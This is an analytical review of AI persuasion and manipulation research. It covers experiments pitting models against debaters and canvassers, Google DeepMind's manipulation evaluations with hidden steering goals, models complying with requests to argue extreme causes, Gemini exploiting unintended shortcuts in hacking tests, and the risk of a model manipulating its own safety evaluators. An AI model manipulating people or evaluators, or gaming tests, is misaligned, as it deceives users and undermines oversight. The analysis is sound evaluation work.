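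The next step, reinforcement learning over whole conversations, needs far more practice than human volunteers can easily provide, so Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the listener in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. At each turn, their method estimates the listener's state of mind from the probabilities inside that model, so the persuader gets a score for every message instead of one at the end. Getting feedback this often from people would require interrupting the conversation.

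Models can practice persuasion on simulated listeners, but these may not respond as people do. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models tried to change the opinions of another model playing a voter. Most succeeded in a high proportion of attempts, and larger models did not consistently do better. Real people are more stubborn, so a model that practices only on simulated listeners could learn little about people. But if developers can make the simulations realistic, persuasion could improve much faster than its slow growth with scale suggests.

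## AI against skilled human persuaders

To compare persuasion with other abilities, we need to know how well models persuade relative to skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 conversations, either a model or another person tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

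In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The models were told to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the British experiments of 2025.

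The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was ordinary online workers, and the second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The third was elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in every group except the first could win £1,000.

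| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so AI clearly beat all four groups. Even the best individuals don't seem to have outperformed it. In the first two experiments, the models averaged 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9. The researchers adjusted these individual estimates toward the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone could produce.

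AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position. They could move further toward it, but they are also the people a persuader most needs to reach.

### Donations

People can report a new opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

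AI's success at changing opinions did not guarantee this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on behavior. Telling a model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to change behavior. In the donation experiment, Claude therefore gave concrete facts about what a gift achieves instead. Only £1 was at stake, however, and people may be harder to persuade when they have to give up more.

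### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

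Persuasive effects probably fade mostly early on. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that monthly rate, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4^10), but in the later experiments about 15% did. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change is fairly lasting.

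Results for other kinds of belief vary. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer toward Republicans afterwards, but most of the change faded within a week. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with textbook-style corrections of false beliefs. The dialogue worked better at first, but much of its advantage was gone after two months.

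*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an exception. Participants' moral judgments had shifted at least as much two weeks after the conversation as immediately after it. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance.

Repeated conversations might produce a larger or more lasting effect than a single one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found no sign of a growing effect over its seven weekly surveys. But participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions averaged only two or three conversations in which it mentioned universal basic income, so this was a weak test of repetition.

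### Newer models against older ones

The first three experiments used six models, including an older and a newer one from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest, followed by a group containing GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. By this ranking, the developer mattered more than the release date, since Opus 4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 consistently performed best, so it may have improved somewhat on Opus 4.1.

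The averages also show no large gain. The first two experiments took place in late 2025, before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out, and their models averaged 13.9 points. Adding the third experiment, with the newer models, lowered the average to 12.9. The participants differed and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the experiments, so the drop doesn't mean that newer models are worse. Persuasion seems to have changed little over a period in which METR's time horizon more than doubled from one Claude model to the next.

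The instructions may have hidden some progress, because all the models in these three experiments were told to use information. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much less persuasive with that instruction than when it was simply told to persuade, and GPT-5.4 may have the same weakness.

### Speed and the number of claims

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To test whether these differences explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters and slowed down the models.

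For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it also counts the models in the third experiment.)

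Slowing the models down took some care, because they followed word limits only loosely. Each day the researchers therefore set a new target length:

new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already complete. If the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, the new target is (54 − 30) / 0.5 = 48 words, which would bring the model's final average to 54.

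With these limits on length and speed, AI's lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Speed and length therefore account for its lead over the best people, but not for all of its skill, since the limited models still did about 5 points better than ordinary online workers.

The number of factual claims seems to matter most for persuasion. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The debaters made about 3 before coaching and 4 to 5 afterwards. Across 13 versions of the experiment, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

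The number of claims doesn't fully predict persuasion, though. The slowed models made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 made the models 4.2 points more persuasive, so at the same rate the extra claims should have put them about 3.6 points ahead of the debaters. Human persuaders may gain more from each claim, perhaps because they choose claims better.

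Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade better. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. If that last explanation is right, a persuader who can offer 37 claims doesn't need to model the listener's mind to work out which one will succeed.

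The claims also don't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (75% against 89%). Participants' suspicions that their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

### Did the models seem more understanding?

Participants in the donation experiment rated Claude higher than the canvassers on every measure, including empathy, the strength of its arguments, and how enjoyable it was to talk to. The empathy rating might mean that Claude won by understanding people better, but people who have just been convinced may also rate their partner highly on everything.

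Slowing the models down also made participants feel less understood, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, even though the models' ability to understand people had not changed. Feeling understood therefore depends partly on how much a partner writes. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people learned fell further, by about 12 points each.

A more empathetic manner also doesn't reliably persuade people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on their donations. In the British experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

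### A game that requires mind-modeling

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model needs to understand its listener. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target prefers C at first because it doesn't know all the facts. If the persuader reveals every fact, the target will choose B. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals the right facts and withholds others.

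The right facts to present depend on what the target knows and values. The persuader could see this information in some games but had to find it out in others. The researchers first used a computer program as the target, which answered questions honestly, never volunteered information, and changed its choice only when the facts favored doing so. They then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or followed their own views. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

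| Target | Target's mind hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Target's mind shown: o3 | Shown: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed twice as many facts. Yet with real people as targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders. When the target was a person with assigned values, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games. The researchers calculated that the facts it revealed in those games would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

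People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They often mentioned what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. People with their own values could also change their minds about what mattered.

This is good evidence that a model can persuade people without first working out what they think, but it doesn't prove that o3 was unable to work that out. Moore and colleagues point out that its failure with the program could also reflect poor planning or a mismatch with such an uncooperative partner. They tested only one model, from April 2025, and the 94% win rate with people comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17.

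### When personal information helps

In Moore and colleagues' last experiment, showing o3 what people knew and valued raised its success rate from 43% to 94%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because the gain is not statistically significant when the researchers include more of the games they had excluded. But the measured gain is far larger than the 0.43 points that personalization added in the 2025 British experiments.

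The best-known evidence for personalization comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than in debates between people without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The information did not detectably help human opponents.

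These figures compare GPT-4 with people. To isolate the effect of personal information, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The information therefore raised the odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a range from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be zero or very large. A gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale would raise the odds by only a few percent, which is within that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The British estimate is much more precise because it comes from tens of thousands of people, while Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4.

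The tasks also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It couldn't win by making many arguments, which may be why it did no better than ordinary people when it had no personal information. With so little space, choosing the right argument may matter more. In the British experiments, models could cover many arguments in one conversation, so they had less need to predict which would work.

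The type of information probably matters too. In Moore and colleagues' game, a persuader learns exactly which facts will change the target's choice. Someone's age and education are much weaker clues to what would change their mind about school uniforms.

Trials of short texts are broadly consistent with this explanation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, advertisements for sneakers and a weekend in Rome worked better when ChatGPT wrote them to suit each reader's personality than when they were generic. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) showed people six charity appeals that were correctly personalized, falsely personalized or generic. Models' appeals beat human-written ones in all three conditions, so their advantage did not depend on knowing the reader. Nobody has yet varied both message length and personal information in one experiment, which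 would be the clearest test.

### Persuasion ahead of other work

Some of AI's lead may come from the design of the British experiments. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. They were also talking to strangers, and people may trust a friend or their own doctor more than any chatbot. Experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than debaters.

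The models' lead would probably be smaller in spoken debates. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at around 150. At that rate, a model's typical 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say. A talking model would still have more facts available than most people, but it could no longer deliver them several times faster.

The participants were also paid to have the conversation. In ordinary use, a persuader first has to get people to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbots with hidden instructions never mentioned a basic income to 40% of their users, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform.

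Within these limits, models were more persuasive than expert humans by late 2025, when the best agent could match professionals on only a few percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman's forecast was right to that extent, and models compared better with skilled humans at persuasion than at much other work. There is little sign that their persuasion was also improving faster, since newer models were not clearly more persuasive than older ones.

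The lead is also weak evidence about mind-modeling. It came mostly from writing quickly and knowing many facts, and even small models can write quickly. In the 2025 British experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model moved opinion by about 6 points, more than ordinary people did in the later experiments, although the participants and issues differed. A model may therefore become as persuasive as most people while still weak at both technical work and belief reasoning, so tests of those skills could give little warning of this.

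## Tests of manipulation beside tests of other dangerous skills

The persuasion experiments did not test the same models on hacking or other technical skills. Some developers test both social and technical skills when they check a new model for danger. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers harmful manipulation, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's tests are the most useful for this question because the company has reported on successive Gemini models, so we can see which skills improved from one model to the next.

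### Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level for each kind of danger by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defining the smallest set of abilities it would need. A model reaches the level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". To reach the level for manipulation, it must be able to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with harm on the same scale. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory but kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

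The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which should give it time to react. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between them a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

This works only if the skill grows between tests by less than the width of the buffer. Suppose the alert threshold is 60 on some scale, the critical level is 80, and the current model scores 55. If the next model gains 10 points, it sets off the alert at 65. If it gains 30, it is already past the critical level when testers get their first warning.

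### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

Hacking and manipulation skills diverged sharply in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Testers gave the models 12 hard hacking challenges, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but experts judged that it could probably have solved those two without the shortcuts. On 13 newer challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks, it solved none from start to finish.

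The manipulation study had 610 British participants. Some discussed a topic with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. The researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user decide.

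Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. The table compares it with the earlier models on all five dangers that Google DeepMind tracks.

| Danger | Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | From 6 to 11 of 12 hard challenges | Further increase | Reached |
| Manipulation | No significant difference | Largest odds ratio stayed at 3.6 | Not reached |
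| Automating AI research | Similar on most tasks, about double on two | Average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 | Not reached |
| Help with weapons | Better on one biology benchmark, no significant change on a virology one | Answers more actionable but still incomplete | Not reached |
| Undermining human control | Similar or lower on most tests | Almost 100% on three tests that no model had consistently solved | Not reached |

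The research scores are relative to a solution written by a human expert. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.

Manipulation is the only one of the five skills without a measured improvement in either step. But the other skills did not improve steadily. Gemini 3 Pro made little progress on the tests of undermining human control, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got almost perfect scores on three of them. Two flat results for manipulation therefore don't rule out a jump in a later model. Most of the tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro used Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, so the extra reasoning may have produced some of its technical gains without helping it manipulate people.

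These results cover models released up to February 2026. Google DeepMind has since expanded its assessment of manipulation, which takes up about 15 pages of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), compared with about 7 for hacking.

### What a study of 610 people can detect

"No significant difference" means little if a study is too small to detect a plausible one. If opinions have a standard deviation of *σ* points, the number of people needed for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* points is:

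*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A plausible difference is 1.59 points, the average gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found for ten times the computation. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points:

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 2.53 ≈ 3,900

In Google DeepMind's study, 421 people talked with a model. If each model talked with 421 people, the study had about a 15% chance of detecting a real gain of 1.59 points. If the 421 were split between the two models, the chance was about 10%. The study could reliably detect only gains of at least about 5 to 7 points, or 3 to 4 if the researchers adjusted for people's initial opinions as precisely as in the earlier example. It could easily have missed a gain of 3.5 points, the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

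The result is therefore weak evidence that manipulation has stopped improving, but better evidence that it is improving more slowly than hacking. Google DeepMind reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that people change their minds after talking to the model by the odds that they do so after reading the cards. If 20% of card readers change their minds, their odds are 0.25. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the odds for people who talk to the model are 0.9, so 47% of them change their minds.

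With 421 people per model, a new model would have to raise that 47% to about 57%, a gain of 0.4 in log-odds, for the study to detect the improvement reliably. If only a quarter as many people counted toward the measure, because the models shared participants and half of those participants already agreed with the model's position, the gain would have to be about 0.8. The rise from 6 to 11 hacking challenges is a gain of 2.4, so the study would have detected an equally large improvement in manipulation.

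Even in log-odds, the two tests aren't fully comparable. Testers count a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts, while the manipulation study averages over many people. If a model gets 50 attempts and its chance of success on each one rises from 1% to 5%, its chance of solving the challenge rises from 39% to 92%. In log-odds, a gain of 1.7 per attempt becomes a gain of 2.9 for the whole challenge. This is a sensible way to measure the danger, because hackers can keep trying until something works, but it makes progress look faster than an average would.

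Twelve challenges are also very few. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro solved every challenge its predecessors had, plus five more. If the old and new models were equally skilled, each of those five would be as likely to be solved by only the old model as by only the new one, and the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time. So the gain in hacking would narrowly miss the 5% standard for statistical significance too. The hacking gain is still easier to believe than a gain in manipulation would be, because coding scores rose quickly over the same period and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on hacking again.

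A manipulation study large enough to detect 1.59 points would take 7,800 ten-minute conversations, which would cost only about $26,000 at the price Barnes assumed for paid chats. Testers could also compare every new model with the same old one. If each generation added 1.59 points, a model four generations newer would be 6.4 points ahead, and about 240 people per model would be enough to detect that.

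### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The sample is large enough, but the experiments tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so they can't show a trend across models. They do show whether a model's propensity to manipulate indicates how effective it is at manipulation.

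Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, and divided the money again. They could then stake a bonus payment on their decision. The model always had a hidden goal, such as steering people toward the risky fund. For one group, it was instructed to use manipulative cues, including guilt, fear and false urgency. For another, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards that presented only one side of the issue.

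A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. If replies were independent, about 84% of five-reply conversations with those instructions would contain a cue, compared with 37% of those without.

This large difference in propensity often had no detectable effect on the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures, and neither significantly beat the other. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but not significantly better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. The main exception was health, where only the manipulative version beat the cards at reversing people's preferences.

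The researchers could have missed small effects here too. If the three subjects had equal numbers of participants, each version of the model talked to about 1,100 people per subject. With groups that size, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in the share of people who acted on the model's advice only if it was about 6 percentage points or more.

Individual cues also had mixed results. Participants changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, but the model may also have used them because someone was already resisting.

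Another weakness of the efficacy score is that it counts every change of mind, including those based on good evidence. A model that informed people well could score as high as one that frightened them. Because the score measures persuasion, even a clear rise from one Gemini model to the next would not show that the models had become better at manipulation in the strict sense.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, emphasizes that Gemini's success on one subject did not predict its success on another. It did best in finance and worst in health. Part of the difference may come from the comparison material, since the health cards were written as reviews and were unusually persuasive. Gemini's safety training on health may also have held it back, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. Results also differed by country, with significant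 differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries. A flat trend among 610 British participants may therefore not apply to other people or subjects.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that counting cues is still worthwhile, because manipulation disrespects people's ability to reason even when it fails. But counting cues can't replace testing whether manipulation works. Judged by cues alone, Gemini 3 Pro would seem a more dangerous manipulator than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the human study found no such difference. Gemini also used cues more often with simulated people than with real ones, so simulated tests may exaggerate how often a model manipulates its users.

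### Willingness to argue for harmful causes

A model may also refuse to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, introduced a test of whether models try to persuade when asked, regardless of whether they succeed. In one of its examples, Gemini tries to talk a user into joining the terrorist group ISIS.

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade when asked to on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on clearly harmful ones. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even without tricks to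 get around its safeguards.

All three companies' models became more capable in the meantime, but two companies' models became less willing and the third's became more willing. Willingness therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models to behave, not on their general ability. It can also change between releases, so an old result is weak evidence about a new model.

Refusals also complicate tests of skill. A model that declines to argue won't change anyone's mind, however persuasive it could be, and if the next version stops refusing, its skill will seem to have increased sharply. To measure skill alone, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Testing that version also matters for safety, because people can remove the refusals from models with public weights.

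### Which alarm goes off first

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had still not reached the one for manipulation.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory found the opposite order. The July 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a yellow line as an early warning for each danger and a red line for intolerable risk. None of the models it covers had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed it for hacking or for AI research without human control.

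Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer than the models in the Shanghai report, which should have made them more likely to set off an alert for manipulation. The disagreement therefore probably comes more from the tests and thresholds than from the models. The Shanghai researchers issued their warning because models influenced people's opinions effectively. Google DeepMind also found that its models influenced opinions, but its critical level requires substantial changes in high-stakes situations that would lead to severe harm. A model could therefore meet the Shanghai standard long before it met Google DeepMind's.

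Neither laboratory's results show that persuasiveness rises with general ability. In the Shanghai laboratory's later tests, which used models as listeners, larger models did not consistently persuade better. A UK AI Security Institute report on AI trends also covers persuasion alongside technical dangers, but its persuasion data come from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their finding that persuasiveness grows with scale.

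Thresholds can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with weapons, and at first the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. The company then revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. After that, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on a biology benchmark but did not reach the alert threshold.

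## Which tests should come first

Developers have limited time and staff to test a model before release, so they have to decide which dangers to check first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all have safety frameworks that cover chemical and biological weapons, but the companies disagree about manipulation.

### How developers and regulators rank manipulation

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category.

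Since then, OpenAI has tracked a danger only if it meets the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). There must be a plausible route to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it as easily with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

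OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but severity and speed seem most likely, because propaganda usually causes deaths only by influencing many people's decisions over months or years. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

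The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion is no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers it studies but doesn't yet track. But one research category, long-range autonomy, still covers a form of influence, because OpenAI's definition includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 about legal requirements in California and the EU, includes manipulation again, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three (hacking, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single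 incident. Manipulation could meet that threshold more easily, for example by starting a bank run.

Google DeepMind announced a critical level for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The April 2026 version of the framework keeps that level and recommends the same security for models that reach it as for models that reach the hacking or weapons levels. It also adds lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, but has none for manipulation.

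Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for manipulation or hacking. The policy discusses manipulation mainly as a propensity, because evidence that models don't tend to manipulate users would help show that they won't commit sabotage. Anthropic assesses hacking and manipulation under a separate compliance framework, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not manipulation.

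The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does include harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code, under which developers always assess hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as distorting people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. According to PPC Land, by July 2025 OpenAI had committed to the Code, Anthropic intended to sign it, and Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainties.

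OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both cover manipulation in the documents they write for regulators, but set no threshold for it in the documents that express their own priorities. They seem to cover it more because of legal requirements than because of any new evidence about persuasion.

### The case for testing manipulation early

General benchmarks may give little warning of manipulation. Models out-argued champion debaters while still failing at most freelance work, and GPT-4o became over a third more persuasive in about seven months without any known increase in size. A developer that tests persuasion only after a jump in coding or reasoning could miss a change like that.

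On the other hand, beating debaters doesn't show that a model can cause severe harm. The models' effects on opinion mostly faded within months, and outside the laboratory a persuader first has to get people to discuss the subject. If persuasion becomes severely harmful only at a level far above the best human persuaders, then AI's lead over them isn't urgent. But nobody has established where that threshold is, so it's uncertain whether testing for manipulation can wait.

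Manipulation could also make the other tests unreliable. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind assessments of their own risks, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. If a model could persuade its evaluators to dismiss a worrying result about hacking, they would need to know about that skill before trusting their conclusions about hacking.

Current persuasion tests wouldn't show whether a model can mislead an expert who can check the data, which is very different from changing a stranger's view of the minimum wage in ten minutes. Misleading the expert would take technical skill and an understanding of how the tests work, so this ability will probably develop alongside general ability. It fits better with tests for loss of control than with surveys of political opinion.

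A more practical reason to start early is that developers retire old models, after which nobody can run new trials on them. Even if today's models are harmless persuaders, measuring them now would provide a baseline for noticing faster progress later. This is a good argument for small, regular trials, but not for testing manipulation before everything else.

### The case for hacking and biology first

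Harm from hacking or a biological weapon can be sudden and impossible to reverse, whereas people can often correct a false belief. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for not recommending very costly security for manipulative models: the harm would develop more slowly, and society has ways to defend itself.

Hacking also seems closer to a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had tested but not yet released. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

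If a test shows that a model has critical abilities, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. It is less obvious what a company should do about a high persuasion score, because the same skill could help a medical chatbot convince patients to take their medicine.

But slow harm is easy to overlook, and society has time to respond only if someone notices it. Some of it is also permanent. A country can't easily rerun an election after learning that a campaign of false claims decided it. A company can also run both kinds of test at once, because hacking tests need security engineers, while persuasion trials need survey researchers and paid participants.

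### A priority calculation

The order of the tests should depend on the chance *p* that a model crosses the harmful threshold before the next test, the harm *A* that a test could avert, and the cost *C* of the test.

net value = *p* × *A* − *C*

*A* is less than the total harm, because a test may miss the danger, safeguards may fail, and monitoring may catch the problem anyway. Suppose manipulation does its harm evenly over a year. If monitoring detects and stops it after one month, a test before release can prevent at most the first month's harm, or about 8% of the total. If monitoring takes six months, a test could prevent up to half. With a pathogen, a single attack may do all the damage, so monitoring could prevent little of it.

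The figures below are invented. The 10% for manipulation comes from assuming that monitoring would prevent 80% of the harm and that a test would prevent half of the rest.

| | Hacking | Biology | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing the threshold | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Harm without a test or monitoring | $2 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of harm a test would avert | 40% | 30% | 10% |
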